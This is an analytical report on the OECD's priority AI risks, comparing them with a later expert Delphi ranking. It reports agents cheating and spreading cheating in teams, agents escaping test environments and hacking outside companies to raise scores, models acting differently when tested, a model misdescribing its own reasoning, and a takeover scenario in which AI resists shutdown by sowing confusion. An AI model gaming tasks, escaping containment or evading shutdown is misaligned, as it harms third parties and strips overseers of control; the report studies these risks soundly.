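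Working in groups did increase cheating once one agent had cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The study covered 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

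This matters for control because companies increasingly use agents in large teams. A developer that tested single agents without the extra sentence would have found a cheating rate of 7% and might have considered that acceptable, but the same agents could behave very differently in a team with slightly different instructions. The weak effect of rejection is even more worrying, because people normally correct a system by rejecting its bad work.

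Tests have another weakness. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may have recognised the test. A good result therefore proves less as models get better at telling tests from real use.

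OpenAI's agents got past a barrier that people had built to contain them and hacked outside companies to raise a test score. This was reward hacking with real victims, but it was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI could still pause training afterwards.

The experiments support the first part of the argument for loss of control, that capable systems pursue a measure of success over the intended goal even when people have told them not to. They provide much less support for the last part, that such systems would successfully resist being switched off. The agents used a forbidden method to get a better score on a programming test, which is trivial compared with a takeover. The experiments don't show AI systems seeking power for its own sake.

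### Christiano's warning and the reasons for doubt

Christiano believes the last part is also likely. He helped invent the method of training AI with human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

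He gave several estimates that week and the next, which are easy to mix up.

| Event | Period | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 year | 1 in 3 | Companies don't slow down |
| AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% | None reported |
| AI takeover | 3 years | Nearly 50% | AI companies fail to take proactive steps |

The first figure comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview in which Christiano spoke as a private citizen. The one-year takeover risk comes from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and the three-year figure comes from *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

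The first two estimates are compatible because an AI that could overthrow a government might not do so. If they describe the same future, and a takeover requires such a system, the chance of a takeover within the year, given that the system exists, is about 30% (10 divided by 33). Timing may explain some of the gap, since a system that arrived in November would have had only a few weeks to take over.

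Together, the two takeover estimates imply that the yearly risk rises after the first year. If the risk is 10% in the first year, it would have to be about 25% in each of the next two for the total to reach 50%, because the chance of avoiding a takeover for all three years would be 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75, or roughly 0.5. This is a rough calculation from rounded numbers, and only the three-year figure depends on what the companies do.

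His reasoning starts from reward hacking. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In the interview with Patel, he expected that fixing these faults and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal the technology, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

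Christiano thinks people might be unable to switch off an AI system for reasons that have more to do with politics than with robots. The system could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not know whether to blame the AI, the company or the government, and the system could add to the confusion, as Gibbs reports. People already distrust governments and technology companies, so this is at least easier to believe than an army of machines. It would still require an AI that could plan over a long time without anybody noticing, and the experiments on cheating provide no evidence on whether an AI could do this.

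Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, also said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Both researchers are eminent, but they were already known for this concern, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one of them had been a sceptic.

The final version of the international report on AI safety, from early 2025, acknowledged fears about loss of control but found that expert opinion varied greatly, according to Computer Weekly. The OECD had cited Yann LeCun for the view that the worry is premature, but by late 2024 Emerj counted him among the sceptics who had acknowledged that human-level AI might arrive within five to ten years. Someone who accepts that timeline can still doubt that such AI would escape control, since engineers may learn to build safe systems along the way. But governments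 often need five to ten years to agree on a treaty, so it is hardly premature for them to worry about a problem that may be that close.

Nobody has a way to check Christiano's percentages, so they deserve less weight than his description of the mechanism. Experiments support the early steps of that mechanism, but the later steps are more speculative. The difference between 10% and 1% would not matter much to a government, because either would be an intolerable risk of losing control permanently.

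### Severe harm under the other headings

The OECD's summary includes catastrophic outcomes under several other headings, but it uses the word "catastrophic" only in the entry on misaligned objectives.

| Priority risk | Worst harm in the OECD's summary | Who is in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (1st) | Compromised national security and disrupted infrastructure | Human attackers |
| Misaligned objectives (4th) | "Possible catastrophic consequences" | Perhaps nobody |
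| Concentration of power (5th) | Subjugation and authoritarian rule | A few companies or rulers |
| Failures in critical systems (6th) | Deaths, financial collapse, loss of water or electricity | People, but too late to prevent the harm |
| Surveillance (7th) | Authoritarian misuse | Governments or companies |

PPC Land reports that the assessment also warns of catastrophic consequences from race dynamics. This fits the OECD's argument that haste leads to poor testing, but the OECD describes the result more mildly in its own summary, as societal and economic harm.

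Misaligned objectives is the only entry in which AI itself might end up in control. In the other four, people use AI to do terrible things or are harmed by relying on it. The OECD's experts therefore considered very severe harm, but mostly linked it to human ambition and carelessness.

### Biological and autonomous weapons

The summary and abstract don't mention biological weapons or autonomous weapons (those that select and attack targets without a human decision), and no priority risk's heading clearly covers either. The OECD could still discuss them under a broader heading, such as misuse through cyberattacks or the policy of drawing "red lines" around unacceptable uses.

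Participants in the 2022 workshop listed AI in weapons systems, particularly cyber weapons, among the developments that could lead to critical risks, according to the OECD. They feared that people with bad intentions would get hold of such systems, that the weapons would make relations between countries less stable, and that armies would leave more life-or-death decisions to AI that nobody could interpret or verify well enough. Of these concerns, only cyberattacks clearly made the 2024 list.

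The OECD's mandate explains part of the gap. In June 2024, a member of the Expert Group said that national security had not been central to many of the discussions and deserved more attention. The Secretariat replied that defence lies outside the OECD's remit, which limits what it can recommend. This is a good explanation for the absence of autonomous weapons, since defence ministries are their main buyers and military law governs their use.

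That explanation works less well for biological weapons. Preventing an attack with an engineered virus involves laboratories, health services and companies that sell genetic material, and civilian ministries deal with all of them. The OECD had its own work on synthetic biology at the time. Cyberattacks are also a matter of national security, yet they ranked first.

A language model can give somebody who wants to spread a disease knowledge that once took years of training, just as it can for a hacker. But a hacker needs only a computer, whereas spreading a disease requires obtaining materials and carrying out difficult laboratory work, and good advice makes up for only some of the missing skill. The chance of success is therefore lower. The harm could be far greater, because a virus that is already spreading among people can't be fixed overnight the way software can. Each expert had to weigh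 likelihood against harm in a single importance score.

Biological weapons may have been among the 38 risks and scored low, which would mean the experts judged them less important than inequality or opacity. They may also never have been a separate item, in which case nobody asked the experts about them.

Other international experts did include both subjects. The international report on AI safety from early 2025 lists biological and chemical attacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, according to Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. Bengio presented the draft too late to affect the OECD's list, but similar concerns were already public. In November 2023, while the OECD was still working on its survey results, 28 governments and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most advanced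 models could cause "catastrophic harm".

### Does the list understate catastrophe?

Critics can point to the missing headings and the choice of example. The fourth risk, AI systems with the wrong objectives, is broad enough to include the loss of human control, but the example given is biased recruitment. A minister who reads it will probably think of employment law instead.

Defenders of the list can reply that it covers the causes of an AI takeover. A takeover would probably need a misaligned system (the fourth risk), a company in too much of a hurry to test it (the third), and engineers who couldn't see what was going on inside it (the ninth). Governments can work on all three without first settling whether a takeover is possible, which is an advantage in an organisation whose experts disagree. Many laws work the same way. Fire regulations, for example, deal with wiring and exits without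 ranking death by fire as a separate risk.

We can test this reply by taking several catastrophes and asking what would still be missing if governments dealt with every relevant cause listed.

| Catastrophe | Causes on the OECD's list | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Race dynamics, misaligned objectives, opacity | A way to stop a system that evades correction |
| Engineered pandemic | Slow government, perhaps race dynamics | Controls on dangerous biological knowledge and materials |
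| Dictatorship with the help of AI | Manipulation, concentration of power, surveillance | Little |
| Collapse of power supplies or finance | Cyberattacks, failures in critical systems | Little |
| War that autonomous weapons start or widen | Race dynamics | Military rules on who may order an attack |

The reply holds up well for dictatorship and for the collapse of critical systems. It fails for an engineered pandemic, because the main cause is a person who wants to kill many people and gets useful help from AI. Giving the AI better objectives wouldn't stop that person, since a model perfectly aligned in the narrow sense of doing whatever its user intends would be the ideal assistant. The omission is just as large for autonomous weapons, but the OECD had a decent excuse.

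The OECD's list includes the main causes of loss of control, and some of the ten policy priorities would help prevent it. The OECD recommends common safety standards, risk management throughout a system's life, and more research on alignment and on evaluating dangerous capabilities. A government that did all of this would very likely reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

How much a policy would reduce risk depends on the kind of harm. People can discover, stop and partly repair the damage done by biased hiring software, for example through yearly audits and appeals from rejected applicants. In an AI takeover, people would lose the ability to make such corrections, so the precautions have to be in place beforehand: secure test environments, limits on what agents may do without approval, and a reliable way to shut them down. None of the ten policy priorities in the OECD's summary mentions the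 ability to shut an AI system down.

Moratoriums or bans on advanced AI and international declarations on the risks of AGI were among the options that drew less agreement in the survey of the Expert Group, according to the OECD. The experts were so divided in 2023 that the Secretariat could hardly have presented an AI takeover as a consensus priority.

The report could have shown the disagreement by using two headings, one for faulty objectives and one for losing the ability to correct them. Its single heading on misaligned objectives combines a problem that most members took seriously with an outcome on which they were deeply split. The heading on losing the ability to correct objectives might have scored too low to make the top ten, but governments would have learned more from a note on how far apart the scores were than from a clause about catastrophe in an entry on recruitment software.

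## Why did accidents, surveillance, slow governance, opacity and inequality fill the lower half?

A likely reason is that governments were already working on versions of all five risks when the survey began. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (July 2023) named surveillance, lack of accountability and untrustworthy AI in critical infrastructure among the risks experts were raising, and added that some had begun to appear. Privacy regulators and aviation authorities had dealt with similar problems for years. When asked what governments should focus on, experts could reasonably give more points to a problem that nobody was in charge of, such as a race between AI companies.

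Slow governance and opacity also cause harm mainly by contributing to other risks, so some experts may have counted that harm under those risks instead. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same is true of race dynamics, which ranked third.

### Failures in critical systems

The sixth risk is that AI fails in healthcare, transport, finance or energy. DataGuidance paraphrases it as "minor and serious AI incidents", so the risk apparently includes more than disasters.

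AI models learn patterns from past data. When conditions change, those patterns may stop holding, but the model's answers still look as confident as before. Staff who have seen the model get things right many times may stop checking its answers, which the OECD calls "automation bias" in its *Digital Economy Outlook* chapter. If hundreds of hospitals buy the same product, any fault in it affects them all.

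A weak model can spread widely, as happened with a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the system, made by the software company Epic, before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The system missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It also raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was right. Doctors who get that many false alarms will probably start ignoring the alerts, including the correct ones.

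In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car was programmed to pull over after a collision, and it dragged her about six metres while trying to do so. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the car's software had misclassified this one.

There is less evidence for finance and energy. The OECD's summary mentions collapsing markets and failed electricity supplies but gives no example of either. Trading firms that rely on similar models might plausibly all sell at once, but the worst examples under the sixth heading are still predictions.

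### What incident counts measure

Counts of AI incidents are rising, but they are poor evidence about critical systems. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, listed 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor reached 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026.

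The OECD's monitor collects news stories about AI and uses language models to classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. According to the OECD, it processes about 1,000 events a day and keeps around 10, although another part of the same description gives an average of 30 a day. The OECD doesn't check whether the stories are true.

By early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries. Of 17 dated 4 or 5 December, 11 were hazards, meaning no harm had happened yet. They included a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. Two entries covered the same fall in Bitcoin's price. The six incidents included a South Korean pupil who cheated in exams and a romance scam that bank staff stopped in time. None of the 17 described AI failing in a hospital, a transport network, a financial market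 or a power grid.

The totals also depend on how much journalists write about AI. If newspapers published twice as many AI stories, the monitor would probably find about twice as many incidents, even if AI had become no more dangerous. The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But a wave of product announcements would lower that share too, even if AI were no safer.

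Editors' interests also change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some get a growing share of coverage while others fade. Deepfake scams remained prominent in early 2026, alongside a cluster of incidents involving AI agents, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). A reader who relied on either collection might conclude that the main danger of AI is financial fraud.

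A useful measure would divide failures by use, as aviation does with accidents per million flights. For a hospital model, that means counting how many patients it assessed and how often it was wrong, as Wong and colleagues did. Newspapers can't supply those numbers. The OECD has drawn up a common reporting framework and is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, which would at least reduce dependence on journalists.

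### The outages of November 2026

In one week of November 2026, several large organisations lost important computer systems, and many people suspected AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported the following events and explanations in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | Organisation | What stopped working | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | Failure during a server upgrade, involving a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
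| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | All US departures, for more than four hours | Malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments arrived late | Software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, music and support services | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | Technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance |

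The US government and the companies found no evidence that the outages had a common cause or resulted from a cyberattack. Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its failure. Attackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate event.

Six unconnected failures in a week are less surprising than they seem. If outages of this size happened independently at an average rate of two a week, over half of all years would include a week with six or more. Nobody knows the true average, and journalists look harder for outages once the subject is in the news, but a cluster alone is weak evidence of a common cause.

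The NSA's outage is indirectly connected to AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, failed to restart after staff installed the resulting fixes. If Clayton is right, the AI worked well and the hurry to respond caused the damage.

That would be an unusual AI incident, but it might still count as one, because the OECD's definition includes events in which the use of AI "directly or indirectly" disrupts critical infrastructure. A broad reading could cover an outage in which no AI system made a mistake. The experts who scored the sixth risk in 2023 were probably thinking of faulty AI, rather than AI that finds faults faster than people can safely repair them.

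### Surveillance

The OECD is concerned about surveillance because AI can process enough data to track individuals or censor what they write online as they write it. Cameras have been common for decades, but somebody had to watch the recordings. Following one person around the clock takes a team of officers, which limited how many people even a harsh government could follow.

Facial recognition software removes that limit. It turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the list with those of people the police are looking for, so each extra comparison takes very little computing. Language models can do something similar with text, so a censor who used to read a few hundred messages a day can use software to scan every message.

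London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and 10 false alerts. That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces. Eight of the ten people wrongly picked out were Black. Ten is a small number, but even if 40% of all passers-by had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people out of ten only about 1% of the time. The OECD also cites earlier research that found commercial systems more accurate for men and for people with light skin.

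The OECD recounts that a system in China mistook a face on the side of a bus for a pedestrian crossing the road illegally. Other errors have led police to arrest innocent people, mostly in communities of colour.

Better software would reduce those errors, but it would also make the surveillance more effective. A government that wants to identify everyone at a protest benefits from a system that never confuses two faces. So a society can't decide how much of this tracking to allow from accuracy figures alone.

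The European Union's AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. A watchlist of ordinary shoplifting suspects would not qualify. Even for the permitted purposes, police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. The Act also bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

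The limit has a large gap because the strictest rules cover only live identification. Police face looser conditions if they record a crowd and search the footage later, though people in the crowd may feel just as watched. Britain is outside the EU, and its government only began consulting on a specific legal framework for the technology in December 2025, years after London's police first tried it.

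### Slow governance

The eighth risk is that regulation falls behind the technology. A company can release a model as soon as its managers decide to, while a law needs a draft, a majority and usually a transition period. AI changed a lot while the EU AI Act was going through these steps.

| Date | EU AI Act | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 is less than a year old |
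| November 2022 | Governments and parliament are still working out their positions | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Parliament has yet to agree its position | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | Governments give final approval | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | DeepSeek's R1, a free Chinese reasoning model, has been out for two weeks |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |

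The first bans and the duties for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps*. By then, 51 months had passed since the proposal and 32 since the release of ChatGPT. An ability that doubles every eight months, as the AI Security Institute once estimated for the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete, grows about 80-fold in 51 months. That rate comes from a later period and a single field, so the calculation is only illustrative.

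The original proposal classified AI by use, with strict rules for hiring software and medical devices, for example, and contained no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. ChatGPT didn't fit this scheme because people could use it for almost anything, so lawmakers had to add a new set of rules during the negotiations. The restriction on live facial recognition didn't need a similar addition. When the technology changes, a ban on a harmful use is less likely to go out of date than rules about a particular kind of model.

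The EU AI Act's rules could become outdated as training grows more efficient. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If training became three times as efficient each year, an equally capable model would need only a ninth of the computing two years later, and could fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but it has to notice in time that a change is needed.

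Governance isn't always slow. California's SB 53, which requires the biggest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after it was introduced. But lawmakers weren't starting from nothing, since an earlier Californian bill had failed in 2024.

The EU has had trouble implementing even the law it passed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. But its powers over the newest models seem to be having some effect. According to a 4 December 2026 entry on the OECD's monitor, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations.

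Slow governance is only part of the eighth risk, which DataGuidance paraphrases as "inadequate governance mechanisms and institutions". That would include a regulator with good laws but no engineers. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) reports one member's list of four things governments need to regulate AI: technical ability with the budget and authority to use it, the legal power to impose penalties, enough international cooperation to stop business moving elsewhere, and political support. The EU has the power to fine, but the other three are harder to create by passing a law.

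### Opacity

In a conventional program, a programmer can find a rule such as "refuse the loan if income is below $20,000" in the code. A neural network instead contains billions of numbers, each used in many unrelated calculations, so reading them all would not explain its decisions.

A medical project from the 1990s shows why this matters. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was among the most accurate, but a simpler model whose rules people could read had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

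The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same asthma rule, and decided not to use the network on patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). They could fix the asthma rule once they knew about it, but they worried more that the network might contain similar mistakes that nobody had thought to look for.

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside such networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated an internal representation of Texas, then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment is much better evidence than a plausible story about the model,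 because changing the supposed cause changed the answer.

Researchers found that a language model's explanation of its own arithmetic was false. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, where you carry the one. A patient or a judge therefore can't rely on a chatbot's explanation of its own decision, however sensible it sounds.

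The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take a person hours to analyse. An agent that works for a day produces far more text than a short prompt contains. Researchers can sometimes use interpretability to explain how a model reached a particular answer, but they can't yet use it to show that a model is free of dangerous habits.

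Some opacity is a choice. Companies often don't disclose what data they trained on or which tests they ran. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers rate developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed some of the questions, so the scores aren't fully comparable. A government can fix this kind of opacity by requiring disclosure, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

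The OECD explains that opacity worsens other risks because it makes faults harder to identify and correct. Suppose a hospital model assesses 1,000 patients a day and a single fault makes it get five of them wrong. If engineers trace the fault in two days, it affects 10 patients, but if the model's opacity means they need two months, it affects about 300. FINOS's *Lack of explainability*, a risk guide for the financial industry, describes a similar problem for banks, which may not discover that a model fails in certain situations or may be unable to adapt it when markets change.

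Opacity also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A bank can't tell a rejected borrower much about that logic if its own engineers don't understand the model.

Some people think the demand for explanations goes too far. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, because experience showed that it was effective. Human experts also explain their own judgments poorly. This is a good argument for testing models thoroughly, and for many uses a good record matters more than an explanation. But some AI models behave differently when they are being tested, so their test results may not show how they will behave in use.

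### Inequality

Worse inequality ranks tenth among the risks, while a reduction in poverty and inequality ranks third among the benefits. These entries only partly conflict, because poverty can fall while inequality rises. For example, if average income rises from $2,000 to $2,200 in a poor country and from $50,000 to $60,000 in a rich one, the poor country is better off, but the rich country goes from 25 to about 27 times as rich as the poor one.

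Several gaps are involved, and AI may narrow some while it widens others.

| Gap | What may narrow it | What may widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Between workers in the same job | AI gives beginners the know-how of experienced colleagues | Skilled workers may learn to direct AI better |
| Between occupations | AI can do well-paid office work | It may replace routine, poorly paid jobs first |
| Between workers and owners | Lower prices help everyone who buys the product | Profits go to whoever owns the AI |
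| Between countries | Poor countries get expert advice cheaply | Rich ones have the computers, skills and suitable industries |

The best evidence that AI can narrow gaps between workers comes from people in the same job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved most, while the best ones gained little. OECD research on 2014 to 2018 found that AI had not changed the gap between high- and low-wage occupations, but that greater exposure to AI may have been associated with smaller wage differences within occupations. That period predates today's chatbots, so the research is weak evidence about the AI of 2026.

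Neither result covers people who lose their jobs. If a company needs half as many support agents, wages among those who remain may become more equal while overall inequality rises. Wage studies also leave out profits. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* warns that AI could concentrate wealth among those who control the technology.

It treats the gap between countries as the larger concern. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones since about 2000, and AI could slow or reverse this. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) studied the G7, a group of rich democracies, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the member countries best placed to use it, such as the United States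 and Britain. Some other members would gain up to 50% less, mainly because they have fewer industries suited to AI and adopt it more slowly.

An extra 1.3 points of productivity growth a year makes an economy about 14% more productive after ten years, and half that rate makes it about 7% more so. A noticeable gap could therefore open even among rich countries. The International Monetary Fund expects a bigger gap worldwide. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), its economists estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries.

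These are forecasts, and they depend heavily on how quickly people adopt AI. A United Nations report from December 2025 also described a chance for latecomers to catch up, according to Fortune (2025). AI could give farmers better advice and analyse X-rays within seconds, which would help most where doctors are scarce. But many communities still lack electricity, an internet connection or basic digital skills. Some people are also missing from the data, so systems may not work well for them. Language is a further obstacle, because more than half of the openly available training datasets the OECD examined in 2024 were in English.

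For now, AI seems likely to make many poor people better off and to widen the gap between countries. The OECD's third benefit, reduced inequality and poverty, depends on governments sharing the gains. If they did nothing, inequality or poverty could worsen, which is the tenth risk.

### Does a low place mean low concern?

The risk in tenth place still ranked above 28 others. If the average scores of all 38 risks had been spread evenly between 5 and 9, it would have scored about 8, enough to count as "among the most important issues", though the real averages may have been lower.

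Early results from the survey support this reading. The themes that OECD staff drew from the most important fifth of the items included poor governance of high-risk AI and benefits that go to "a select few". These two themes closely resemble the eighth and tenth risks.

The first four policy priorities (liability rules, bans on harmful uses, disclosure and risk management) mainly address unclear responsibility, surveillance, opacity and failures in critical systems, which are all in the lower half of the risk list. Governments know how to write liability rules, so the lower half may contain the risks they can do most about.

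The order within the lower half deserves little trust because it rests on the averages of about 50 voters. All else being equal, chance would affect those averages roughly 2.3 times as much as the averages of a 272-member panel, the size of the one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The cutoff between tenth and eleventh place matters more than any of these differences. Inequality, in tenth place, has its own entry in the OECD's summary, where ministers can read about it. The summary doesn't name the risk in eleventh place, which may have scored only a fraction of a point lower.

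## Do other expert rankings agree?

They mostly agree on the top risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland, is the closest later comparison. Its experts also ranked cyberattacks, race dynamics and concentration of power among the most severe risks, along with a kind of false information. The main differences are that they ranked AI with dangerous capabilities first and misalignment outside the top five.

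### How the MIT and Queensland study worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and experts who misread a definition can correct their answers in the next round. Some members of the OECD's group had proposed a similar method in 2023.

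The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. It was probably more than five times as large as the group that voted in the OECD's ranking. The two panels may overlap slightly, because many of the study's 188 authors took part as experts and one author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, attended the first meeting of the OECD's group.

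The OECD's members helped draw up their own list of risks, while the MIT and Queensland panel was given 24 risks from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. The number with relevant expertise was 163 for opacity, 120 for dangerous capabilities, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, 68 for race dynamics and 34 for environmental harm. People often choose to work on a problem because they think it's serious, so this rule probably raised the scores.

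The severity scale had five levels and covered ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how it worked.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2, minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
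| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each outcome was by 2030. For example, if an expert gives 5% to negligible harm, 10% to minor, 30% to substantial, 35% to severe and 20% to catastrophic, the average severity is 0.05 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.55. This method also gives the chance of catastrophe as a separate number, which the OECD's importance score could not do.

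### The five most severe risks

The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table uses figures from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to show the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, and the chance of catastrophe from each in both scenarios.

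| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Race dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The order of these five means almost nothing, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The estimates of catastrophe are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for concentration of power runs from 12.1% to 24.8% and includes the central estimates for all five.

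Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Mitigation lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but five still had a chance above 10% of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. Most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, according to the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

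Mitigation cut the figure for race dynamics by more than half but the figure for concentration of power by only about 40%, so the panel apparently thought affordable measures could do more about the first risk than the second. One expert called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it.

The researchers warn against reading too much into such differences. A risk that starts high has more room to fall, and they left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined voluntary standards and another a strict law. But the starting level can't explain this difference, since race dynamics started lower than concentration of power and still fell further.

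### How the two lists match

The study's categories don't correspond exactly to the OECD's. The table matches each priority risk to the closest of the 24.

| OECD place and risk | Closest risk in the MIT and Queensland study | How good is the match? | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyberattacks | Weapons and cyberattacks | Loose, because it adds biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons | Top five |
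| 2. Manipulation and disinformation | Disinformation and influence; fraud and scams; false information | Loose, because three or more categories share the subject | False information in the top five, the other two outside |
| 3. Race dynamics | Competitive dynamics | Very close | Top five |
| 4. Misaligned objectives | AI misalignment | Fairly close, but biased hiring belongs under discrimination | Outside the top five |
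| 5. Concentration of power | Power centralisation | Close, though it includes unfair sharing of benefits | Top five |
| 6. Failures in critical systems | Lack of capability or robustness | Loose, because it covers unreliable AI anywhere | Outside the top five |
| 7. Surveillance | Loss of privacy; disinformation and influence | Loose, because surveillance falls partly under each | Both outside the top five |
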